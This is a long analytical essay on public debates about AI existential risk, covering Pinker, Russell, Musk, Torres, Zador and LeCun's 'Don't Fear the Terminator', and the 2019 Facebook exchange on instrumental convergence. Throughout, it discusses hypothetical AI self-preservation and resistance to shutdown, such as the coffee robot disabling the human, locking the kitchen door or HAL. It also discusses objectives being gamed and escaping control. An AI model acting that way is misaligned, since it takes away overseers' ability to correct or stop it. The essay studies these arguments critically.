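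In the 2018 version of his argument, Pinker added that an AI would face physical obstacles. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined an AI that designs a faster processor but needs fabrication plants, enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world to manufacture it. Pinker argued that without human cooperation, even a machine with a will to power would be a brain in a vat. To deal with the threat, he recommended not building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer.

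Of the four claims, this one best describes how people have made other technologies safer. Cars became safer over many decades, partly because engineers studied crashes. The method depends on failures small enough to learn from, and on a machine that does not work against the people correcting it. On the first condition, Pinker argued that slow progress and dependence on factories would limit the damage an early system could do. On the second, he asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards, and answered with his claims that people who fear this are projecting alpha-male psychology onto machines and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Neither claim covers a machine that disables a safeguard because the safeguard interferes with a goal people gave it.

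Russell favoured testing but doubted that it could give much confidence in a system more powerful than its testers. He gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel had tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples but missed a fault that made some results wrong. (He said the fault was in multiplication, but it was in division.) A mathematical proof that the circuit met its specification would have caught the fault. With an advanced AI, he thought, engineers would have to be sure that the program and the world together would develop in ways people would be happy with, which is much harder than being sure that arithmetic is correct.

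In 2018, Pinker had supported his case by quoting Russell, who disagreed with him, as saying that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker took the remark as a reason not to worry, since avoiding disasters is part of what building AI means. But this is reassuring only if AI researchers already have something like the bridge builder's methods. Russell told Pinker on the podcast that "we literally do not have a clue" how to show that a machine's ranking of possible futures is close enough to the human one.

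### Musk and Torres

The best-known reply to Pinker was a tweet by Elon Musk. On a Wired podcast in February 2018, Pinker had said that if Musk were serious about the AI threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, according to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (2018). Musk replied on 27 February that "humanity is in deep trouble" if even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, as in a car, and general AI. He wrote that general AI would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function" (Morris, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, 2018).

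Musk was right that someone can build self-driving cars without believing that all AI is safe. He gave no source for the figure of a million. The open-ended utility function was the part of his reply relevant to Pinker's argument, but he did not explain what it meant or why anyone would build a machine with one.

An interviewer later put Musk's distinction to Pinker. He replied that general AI does not exist and is "probably an incoherent concept", a sloppy extrapolation from differences between individual people, in the text C C posted in *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*. He added that a system pursuing one goal and oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", as ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him. *Enlightenment Now* had already described intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals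 in certain domains. Pinker argued about the concept of general AI again in July 2022, with Scott Aaronson, in the exchange recorded in the blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

In 2018 Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, attacked the chapter's scholarship in *A detailed critique of one section*, which goes through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence. Torres accused Pinker of taking at least two quotations completely out of context, selecting convenient facts from his sources, and fighting "a small village of straw men", including one about superintelligence with the wrong values. Torres also complained that Pinker hardly cited any scholars who study existential risk and relied on magazine and newspaper articles instead. One was a Salon article on superintelligence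 that Torres had written for a general audience and thought had no place in a book like Pinker's.

Torres also objected to Pinker's division of the debate into pessimists and optimists. Many of those most worried about extinction, including Bostrom, hope that technology will bring an extremely good future. Pinker had recommended treating genuine threats as problems to solve rather than as apocalypses in waiting. Torres replied that Bostrom already did so, because Bostrom called doom the default outcome of superintelligence only in the sense that it would follow if nobody solved the problem of controlling it.

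The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had met Pinker at an event shortly before the book came out, thought Torres's rebuttal was crushing, if slightly dry, and described the chapter as "jam-packed with bad scholarship" (Häggström 2019). Torres published a shorter version of the rebuttal in Salon on 26 January as *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019). Pinker's response appeared three days later on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

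Torres's complaints mostly concern how Pinker treated his opponents, and bad sourcing would not make Pinker wrong about machines. But the complaint about straw men has some merit when applied to AI. Popular Science's version of the chapter lists "amassing resources" among the goals that natural selection bundled with human reasoning. It does not address Omohundro's argument, by then ten years old, that a machine could seek resources to achieve some other goal.

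### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. On the podcast eight months later, he summarised its argument as a criticism of what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He accepted some responsibility for the model, since he had based the first three editions of his textbook on it. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want, and he thought this uncertainty would change how they behave.

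Pinker spoke first on existential risk, and this time he addressed self-preservation as a subgoal. He described the argument accurately enough, saying that a system with the goal X must maximise its own survival at all costs because "you can't achieve X if you don't exist". "I think that's fallacious," he said. He gave the example of his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run out. A manufacturer could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power ran down, he said, but nobody would buy it. He also noted that a bee dies when it stings an intruder, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

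The examples show that a complex system need not protect itself, but Omohundro and Bostrom had not claimed otherwise. An iPhone doesn't make plans, so it cannot recognize that falling into a toilet would interfere with them. The point about buyers has some force, though people do buy robot vacuum cleaners that return to their chargers before the battery dies.

The bee fits the instrumental argument quite well. Suppose a worker would bring the hive one more gram of honey in the rest of its life, and an intruder will eat 500 grams unless something drives it off. If a sting has a one in a hundred chance of doing that, it saves five grams on average and loses the one gram the bee would have brought by living. A bee that planned for the good of the hive would sting, but on a day with no intruder it would stay alive. Under the instrumental argument, a machine likewise has a reason to survive only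 when surviving helps with its goal, a condition that Pinker's "at all costs" leaves out.

Russell did not respond to Pinker's most relevant argument, about the phone and the bee. He said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who thought the problem was a will to dominate, and called that idea a straw man. He then cited Omohundro for the claim that a very powerful optimiser with any finite list of goals would try to acquire computing power and other resources. Pinker did not respond to this claim, which was Russell's most relevant argument.

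Pinker and Russell argued longest about whether the frightening examples depend on giving a machine a single goal. Pinker said that even stupid artefacts have several goals, and gave the example of a car, which is designed to get from A to B but also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring", because a machine with many goals still has to rank possible futures, and the ranking works as one goal.

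The dam shows what he meant. Suppose its designers now give the machine three goals and combine them in a score:

score = −10 × (error in water level, in metres) − 1,000 × (houses flooded) − (cost of power)

Plan A leaves the level 0.1 metres off, floods no houses and uses 4 units of power, so it scores −5. Plan B gets the level exactly right, floods no houses and uses 1 unit, but dries out a wetland that nobody thought to list. It scores −1, so the machine chooses it. The designers can add the wetland, but the same thing can happen with anything else they left out. Russell's own example was the colour of the sky. Nobody would include it in a list of human values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

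He is right that having several goals does not remove the problem in principle. He also granted that adding more goals reduces the risk, which is consistent with Pinker's view that the remaining risk could be tiny. The size of that risk depends partly on how many plans the machine can consider. If the controller can only open and close one gate, its designers can probably foresee everything it might do to the wetland. Russell was thinking of machines that would find plans no person could conceive of. Pinker replied that the world is too complicated for such machines, since they would have to learn about it through experiments that take time. He argued that the complexity that makes a machine's failures hard to predict also makes superintelligence hard to achieve.

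That is a good reason to doubt an all-knowing machine, but a weaker reason to doubt one that only plans better and faster than its opponents. Russell compared such a machine to the American forces in the first Gulf War, who made decisions faster than the Iraqis could respond. Pinker objected, correctly, that comparisons like this assume the machine is competing with us. The war illustrates what better planning can do to an enemy, but the reason a machine would come into conflict with us has to come from the argument about goals.

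Pinker also disputed the idea that people should worry about extinction, however unlikely, because it would be so bad. By that reasoning, he said, they should guard against toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether he would still dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them. The reply explains why Russell thought the two cases should be treated differently, though it does not show that AI is dangerous.

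Pinker and Russell both made concessions. Pinker agreed that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and said he had perhaps overestimated AI researchers' common sense if they needed to be warned against building one. He called Russell's example an excellent argument against giving an all-powerful machine the sole goal of maximising human happiness, though he doubted that anybody needed to hear it. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by a solution or strict limits on development. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of the century, later than most AI experts expected. He also acknowledged that his own proposal could fail because a machine might change what people want to make them easier to satisfy. Both agreed that deep learning alone would reach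 its limits.

By the end, Pinker and Russell disagreed mainly about what deserved attention. Pinker thought institutes and clever people were wasting a limited "worry budget" on exotic scenarios when they could be working on climate change. He closed by saying that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's, but that the word "existential" did not help with ordinary safety concerns. Russell answered that it was hard to disagree about focusing on reasonable risks. He was concerned with whether the money going into AI would produce systems with global consequences, and he thought the algorithms that choose what people see on social media were already having such consequences.

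## September 2019: The essay “Don't Fear the Terminator”

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American's blog network published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion essay in which Zador and LeCun made the argument from evolution. LeCun had made parts of this argument on the festival panel the year before, and Pinker had been making a similar one since 2014. The essay set off the Facebook exchange between LeCun and Russell.

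Zador and LeCun began with films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew to preserve itself, and in *The Terminator* the defence system Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. They thought science fiction had made it almost a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, probably including taking control of people. Their argument against this goes roughly as follows:

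1. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring. People therefore tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
2. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal, so it no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do.
3. Living things pursue survival and reproduction because natural selection built those goals into their nervous systems as instincts.
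4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
5. An AI therefore has no such instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
6. So people are unlikely to end up under the control of machines by accident.

Step 5 depends on the usual unstated assumption that self-protective behaviour can come only from natural selection. Zador and LeCun also shifted from "can" to "will". They wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set, but in the last paragraph they predicted that robots will remain under our command even in the worst case. The prediction doesn't follow, because a system that can serve our goals may still fail to do so.

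Step 4 was true of AI systems in 2019 but may not stay true. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that "evolvable" AI might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Their concern is compatible with what Zador and LeCun said about the origin of instincts. It would apply only to systems that copy themselves with variations, where something other than human choice determines which copies last.

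### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun suggested that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of dominance. They wrote that female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs, while males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and Zador and LeCun wrote that the females do not seek dominance and the males occasionally fight over them. They concluded, as LeCun had suggested on the panel, that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

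The statement about female Asian elephants closely matches the findings of de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016), in *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*. In 1,923 hours of observation in a Sri Lankan national park, they recorded only 75 interactions in which one female dominated another or gave way to her. A Kenyan study of African savannah elephants recorded 264 in 1,161 hours, counting only aggressive encounters. The researchers also tested whether the results formed a consistent ranking, in which A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. The African results were more orderly than chance could explain, but the Asian ones were not. The Asian females showed a weak order by age. The older animal won 56 per cent of the interactions, the younger won 19 per cent, and the rest were between females in the same age group.

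Observers may have missed some of the ranking because elephants could establish dominance through chemical signals or sounds too low for people to hear, as the researcher Chelliah pointed out in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016). Asian elephants' behaviour also varies by place. *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* (Gautam and Vidya, 2023) describes a crowded, food-rich grassland at Kabini in southern India where females often clash with members of their own clan, and more often with those of other clans. Earlier researchers who followed three clans for three years in a neighbouring forest saw only one clash between clans.

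African elephants are a bigger problem for the claim about testosterone. *Dominance rank relationships among wild female African elephants, Loxodonta africana* (Archie, Morrison and colleagues, 2006) found that older, larger females consistently dominated younger, smaller ones in the same family in two populations in Kenya and Tanzania. African and Asian elephants separated about six million years ago. The animals in both studies were female, yet African elephants have a clear hierarchy and Asian elephants barely have one.

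De Silva and colleagues attributed the difference to the environment. The Sri Lankan park gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year and the Kenyan site about 350, and the Sri Lankan elephants face no serious threat from predators. A female there who does not want to be subordinate can leave and feed elsewhere. On the savannah, leaving is riskier and food and water are harder to find, so rank matters more. This explanation supports Zador and LeCun's view that dominance does not simply come with intelligence, but it does not involve testosterone.

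The evidence is better for males. Male Asian elephants compete for females and go through musth, a reproductive state that begins with a surge of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone (*Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*). Among wild male chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, higher-ranking males had more testosterone (*The costs of dominance*). In 156 males of a small Madagascan primate, the correlation between testosterone and an index of dominance was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation (*Revisiting the Trivers-Willard theory on birth sex ratio bias*). These correlations do not show that testosterone causes dominance, since winning fights might also raise testosterone. In humans, testosterone promotes whatever behaviour gains or keeps status in the situation, according to *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum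 Game after players’ status increases* (Inoue, Burriss and colleagues, 2023).

Zador and LeCun made orangutans sound more peaceful than they are. At Gunung Palung in Borneo, 81 per cent of the males researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans (*Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*). Females rarely fight, but elsewhere in Borneo a female and her male partner attacked an older female for 33 minutes and killed her. Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack* described it as the first lethal aggression researchers had seen among orangutans. The female Bornean orangutans discussed in *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec, Kunz and colleagues, 2016) tend to be intolerant of unrelated females. One killing is weak evidence of how females usually behave, but it makes the claim that they do not seek dominance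 too simple.

Comparisons across primates do not link hierarchy to males in particular. In *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026) analysed 156 records of who beat whom in 38 species. One measure, steepness, is higher when high-ranking animals win more reliably. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for females and 0.82 for males. They warned that such measures depend heavily on how many interactions observers record. Steepness also reflects how orderly a hierarchy is rather than how much any animal wants to climb it, so the result is only modest evidence against Zador and LeCun.

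None of these studies compares testosterone with intelligence as a predictor of dominance, which the essay's conclusion would require. Zador and LeCun instead compared males and females of the same species. If the sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence cannot explain why one fights more, but they differ in more than testosterone. Zador and LeCun themselves explain fights among male elephants as competition for mates, since only the strongest males mate.

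Machines have no testosterone, which would be reassuring if the hormone were the main cause of dominance-seeking. But animals may fight for rank partly because they need scarce things they can't easily get elsewhere, and a machine could be in a similar situation. Elephants' behavior doesn't show how a machine would respond, because elephants have an evolved need for food and offspring.

Even if every detail about the animals were right, the examples would show only that a creature can be intelligent without a drive to dominate, not that harm requires such a drive. A company that clears a forest for palm oil can do terrible harm to the orangutans living there without anyone at the company wanting to dominate them.

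### Goals, subgoals and Asimov's First Law

Zador and LeCun defined intelligence as serving a goal, but they never considered what else an agent might need to reach that goal. The essay treats survival only as an instinct and does not mention Omohundro's argument, made eleven years earlier, that survival is useful for almost any goal.

"Don't Fear the Terminator" could have used HAL to ask whether a machine might protect itself to complete a task, without any survival instinct. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL knows the astronauts plan to disconnect it and tells one of them that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. HAL's reason comes from its assigned task, so it fits Omohundro's account at least as well as it fits a survival instinct. A film can't show that a real computer would behave this way, but Zador and LeCun used HAL to describe what their opponents feared, and many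 of those opponents were worried about task-driven behaviour rather than instinct.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) link this kind of resistance to badly specified goals. In their account, a machine resists when people notice it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it. Whether people would lose such a conflict depends on how capable the machine is, and Swoboda and colleagues assume it is superintelligent.

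Zador and LeCun cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They wrote that Asimov proposed it because he recognised that intelligence can serve any goal, and went straight on to say that we are unlikely to end up under the thumbs of digital masters. But an engineer can't build a machine that follows the law from its English wording alone. Somebody has to turn "harm" into something the machine can detect and weigh. If a hospital robot counts only falls as harm, it can get a perfect score by never letting patients out of bed.

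The First Law's ban on harm through inaction also gives a robot a reason to stay switched on. If a robot lifeguard's owner wants to turn it off for the night while two people are still swimming, the First Law gives it a reason to refuse, because it can't rescue anyone once it is off. Asimov's Second Law requires obedience only when obeying doesn't conflict with the First. His Third Law, which the essay leaves out, requires robots to protect their own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov's robots had no evolutionary past either, and their fictional designers gave them self-preservation on purpose.

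Zador and LeCun ended their essay by saying that if the worst happens, "we will have only ourselves to blame". That could also be true of a machine takeover, since people would have built the machine and chosen its objective. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that AI endangers humanity only through human failings. They reply that tracing every possible disaster back to a human failing makes the claim trivially true and useless for deciding which disasters to prepare for.

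### The distraction argument

Zador and LeCun were more concerned about the use of AI as a weapon, failures in systems that people's lives depend on, and economic disruption than about an accidental AI takeover. They cited a prediction that 47 per cent of US jobs may disappear in the long run. They expected AI to create new jobs as well, but thought some workers would be left behind and that inequality could grow without new fiscal policies. They also called "unknown unknowns" more concerning than an accidental takeover, though it is hard to see how anyone could rank risks that nobody has identified.

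They said that worry about the Terminator scenario distracts from these risks but did not explain how. Later critics gave better explanations. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial complained that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that it helps companies look concerned about safety while drawing attention away from harm they already cause.

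Legislators and funders have limited time and money. Present harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and often remedies that officials can test. Nobody has an agreed estimate of the chance of a takeover or a tested way to reduce it. Companies have a reason to prefer discussing rules for machines that do not exist yet, because such rules cost them nothing today. This version of the argument can hold even if a takeover is possible, as long as the next hour or dollar would do more good if spent on something else.

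The main reply is that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding. They attribute the surge of investment in AI mainly to ChatGPT rather than to warnings about extinction.

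This is good evidence against the claim that worry about takeover has crowded out everything else. It is weaker evidence against the claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT. California's legislature had also spent time passing the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction and some real trade-offs, such as whether to put effort into removing bias from training data. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the cited laws themselves.

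The argument that fear of a takeover is a distraction can't make up for gaps in the argument about instincts. If a takeover were fairly likely, time spent preventing it would not be a distraction, so Zador and LeCun first had to show that it was unlikely. The risk from weapons also overlaps with the risk of a takeover. The worst future they described was a world war between armies of superintelligent robots under human command, and anyone planning for such a war would need to know whether the robots would obey.

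## September–October 2019: The Facebook exchange between LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador

LeCun linked to the essay on his Facebook page, and people argued about it in the comments. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, dates the exchange to 26 September 2019, the day the essay came out. LeCun and Zador defended their argument, Russell attacked it, and Bengio tried to work out where the two sides disagreed.

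Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, copied the comments into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He posted it on 4 October, according to the mirror site GreaterWrong (2019). He wrote that he had improved the formatting and fixed some typos. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* is a second copy with closely matching wording. It leaves out several minor participants but includes some comments by LeCun that Pace's version lacks.

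### The coffee robot and LeCun's five replies

A commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that the people worried about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal. He said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, for example, would resist shutdown and seek power for the sake of its profits unless people did something special to counteract this. He complained that LeCun had written about AI risk many times without ever addressing the point directly.

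Russell followed with a small Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing that button, although the model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He thought nobody could address the point "because it's a simple mathematical observation". Whether it is that simple depends on details he left out, such as whether pressing the button has any downside for the robot.

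When Bengio asked LeCun for his response, LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason to protect itself disappears and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a superintelligent, very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms (parts of the objective function that penalise harmful behaviour).
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms later, to stop bad behaviour they had not foreseen. Education and laws do this for people.
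4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and energy needs make it vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

LeCun also had a personal grievance against Russell. He pasted in the *Vanity Fair* passage about the coffee robot, in which Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". LeCun took this as an accusation of stupidity, though Russell does not use the word there. He replied that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they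 gave them. Pinker had made much the same objection the year before.

Nobody in the thread responded to LeCun's point that the robot's motive ends with the task. His point is a decent argument for giving machines short tasks with a clear end. But in Russell's example the robot presses the button before the coffee arrives, and Olds's trading program never finishes because there is always more money to make.

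LeCun expanded on physical limits after the commenter Chris Rose asked what advantage superintelligence gives in a fistfight. He wrote that heat limits how much computing fits into a given volume, while energy and the speed of light limit communication. A smarter machine would therefore have to be bigger and use more power, which would make it easier to attack. Someone objected that people cannot predict the behaviour of an intelligence far beyond their own. LeCun answered that a virus cannot predict human behaviour either but can still kill people.

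The virus is a good counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent side always wins. It also means that a machine would not have to be superintelligent to kill people. Viruses succeed largely by copying themselves, which software can do too. A building full of computers is an easy target only if people know which building to attack and the program is not running anywhere else. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that his chess robot would copy itself onto other machines. Russell and Bengio did not challenge the physical argument.

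### Would killing be a good plan?

Zador agreed with most of what LeCun had written, but questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent takes a considerable risk by killing people, because the survivors may retaliate. People might also build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose only purpose is to stop other robots killing humans. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy are "probably close to a set of measure 0". In mathematics, a random pick has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point.

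Russell asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He had claimed only that pressing the button is optimal in the model he described. He also pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he and others are trying to avoid. This second answer is better, because Zador was disputing that machines would exterminate humanity, and a machine behind a force field has escaped human control without killing anyone.

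Zador compared the killer coffee robot to answering X = 642 and Y = −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. That answer is correct, he wrote, but not "particularly natural or likely or good". He thought people fixate on the killer robot because killing is one of their own usual solutions, and that killing is neither a common solution in the natural world nor an effective one in the long run.

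But unlike an equation, an objective function ranks its solutions. If the machine must also maximize X, and X can't exceed 642, its only answer will be 642 and −638, however odd that looks to us. Zador's point about retaliation is stronger because it concerns what the machine would lose by killing. His point about nature is weak because every predator lives by killing other creatures.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later called the debate "really, really confused" and doubted that anyone had changed their mind much. He thought they should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given a particular world and beliefs about what objective a machine might have. Zador's "measure 0" comes close to answering that question, but he gave only informal reasons for it. Russell's single example cannot answer it, because it shows what can happen in one model, not how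 many realistic models resemble it.

LeCun also wrote that instrumental subgoals must drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would show dominance behaviour. But a solitary animal may have little to gain from ruling others, so dominance may not be a useful subgoal for it. Where a subgoal is useful, its strength depends on how much it helps. If staying switched on is the only way to get the coffee, the robot has as much reason to stay on as it has to get the coffee.

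Russell found Zador's proposal to arm some robots against others "frankly terrifying", and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defensive robots would have weapons and could also have the wrong values. LeCun replied that they would be like police rather than an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems and not people.

Somebody still has to write that jurisdiction into the guardian's objective, which is the same kind of problem the guardian was meant to solve. LeCun's confidence in specialists also assumes that stopping a general machine is a narrow job. A chess program can beat a general-purpose AI at chess because both have to play by the same rules. A guardian would have to cope with whatever its opponent tried, including things its designers had never considered, and might need to be nearly as general itself. However, LeCun did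 not rely on the guardian alone, and described his list as "escalating solutions" for the unlikely event that the safeguard terms failed.

### Brakes, safeguards and value alignment

LeCun thought "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour Russell described. He compared the warning to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths. He agreed that they would, but asked why we would be so stupid as not to include brakes.

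Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also found it odd that anyone would design a coffee robot with the ability to kill and no guidelines about when coffee matters less than a life. She called value alignment fundamental, but "not easy, and still a research challenge". She expected future machines to include it, and asked Russell why anyone would build them without it. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, replied that Russell obviously wanted aligned machines too. The obstacles he saw were that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective function, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

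Suppose the coffee robot's designers take LeCun's advice and write

score = 10 × (coffee delivered) − 100 × (people injured)

The robot will no longer press a button that hurts someone. But if it can lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches its switch, it scores 10, because it delivers the coffee and injures nobody. The designers can add a term for locked doors, and perhaps another for hiding the switch. For a simple robot in one kitchen, the list may be short enough to finish, and LeCun would be right. Mallah's objection is stronger for a machine that can generate many plans.

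Russell answered Rossi's question about why anyone would build machines that do not share our values: "That's what we are doing, all the time." He blamed the standard model of AI, with its fixed objective, and gave three examples. Social media companies had maximised clicks on content. Google had trained a photo-labelling program to minimise total errors, and it labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas, an error that its training objective counted the same as mixing up two breeds of dog. The third example, which Russell credited to the computer designer Danny Hillis, was fossil-fuel companies maximising profit. He saw "no hope" of working out the right values beforehand and putting them into a machine, and said researchers would have to change the way they do AI.

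These examples show that clever people do deploy bad objectives, which LeCun had treated as almost unthinkable, but not that people would be equally careless with a machine they knew could kill them. Rossi remained more optimistic than Russell and thought combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning could help bring alignment closer.

### Bengio's mediation

Bengio wrote that the group was making progress towards a healthy debate, and summarised it. In his summary, LeCun and Zador say that people would be stupid to build dominance instincts into AI. Russell replies that dangerous behaviour can arise without those instincts, from imperfect alignment and from subgoals. LeCun and Zador answer that people would be stupid not to program suitable laws of robotics. Russell fears that there will always be a gap between what people want and what the machine pursues, and that a powerful enough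 machine could exploit it, just as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.

For Bengio, the main question was whether people can handle misaligned values. He thought it was reasonable to expect that they will be able to, but he was not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

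If failure meant extinction, that remaining one in a thousand would be a large risk. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it works out at 7.7 million expected deaths. Two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether that was acceptable. Bengio's suggestion fits Russell fairly well, since Russell told Pinker the next year that he did not find extinction by AI particularly plausible. It explains LeCun's position less fully, because LeCun thought the dangerous behaviour would be easy to prevent. He and Russell disagreed about the difficulty of the problem as well as the acceptable risk, and neither gave a number of his own.

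Bengio raised a worry that the others had hardly discussed. Even if engineers knew how to prevent rogue AIs, he asked, how could anyone guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous one, out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power? The AI would not need to be superintelligent. He thought the alignment problem applies to powerful people and companies too, and mentioned corruption and the lies companies tell to sell cigarettes and oil. AI would make this worse by giving more power to one person or organisation. LeCun's point about brakes does little to address this worry, because it assumes that whoever builds the machine wants it to stop.

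Zador agreed with much of this summary, including that value alignment was important and unsolved. He noted that new technologies often have unintended effects. People used to recite the whole *Odyssey*, he said, but books weakened our memories. Better food production contributed to obesity, and social media was disrupting politics in ways that surprised him. He still thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues, but allowed that they could be a metaphor for all the frightening things AI might lead to.

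### The dispute over Facebook's objective

LeCun replied that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give people a reason not to steal. Societies even do this with corporations and governments, which he described as superhuman and superintelligent entities. He considered this more a matter of law, economics and ethics than of AI. He wrote that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and taken measures against clickbait.

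Russell said this supported his argument, because Facebook had stopped after using the wrong objective. The platform was not especially clever, he wrote, but it had enormous power because billions of people spent hours a day on it, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". He was glad the company had reset the objective, but assumed that the platform was still optimising a fixed one. He added that it belonged to a profit-maximising corporation, "which means we cannot switch it off". LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects emerge and people take measures to correct them.

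LeCun's dates were about right. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), then the company's head of News Feed, described the new ranking as "less about consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*.

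In 2021 reporters obtained internal documents about the replacement. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a comment of any substance, then reduced the total if the people involved were not close. Between equally close people, ten angry comments therefore counted for more than 250 likes. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

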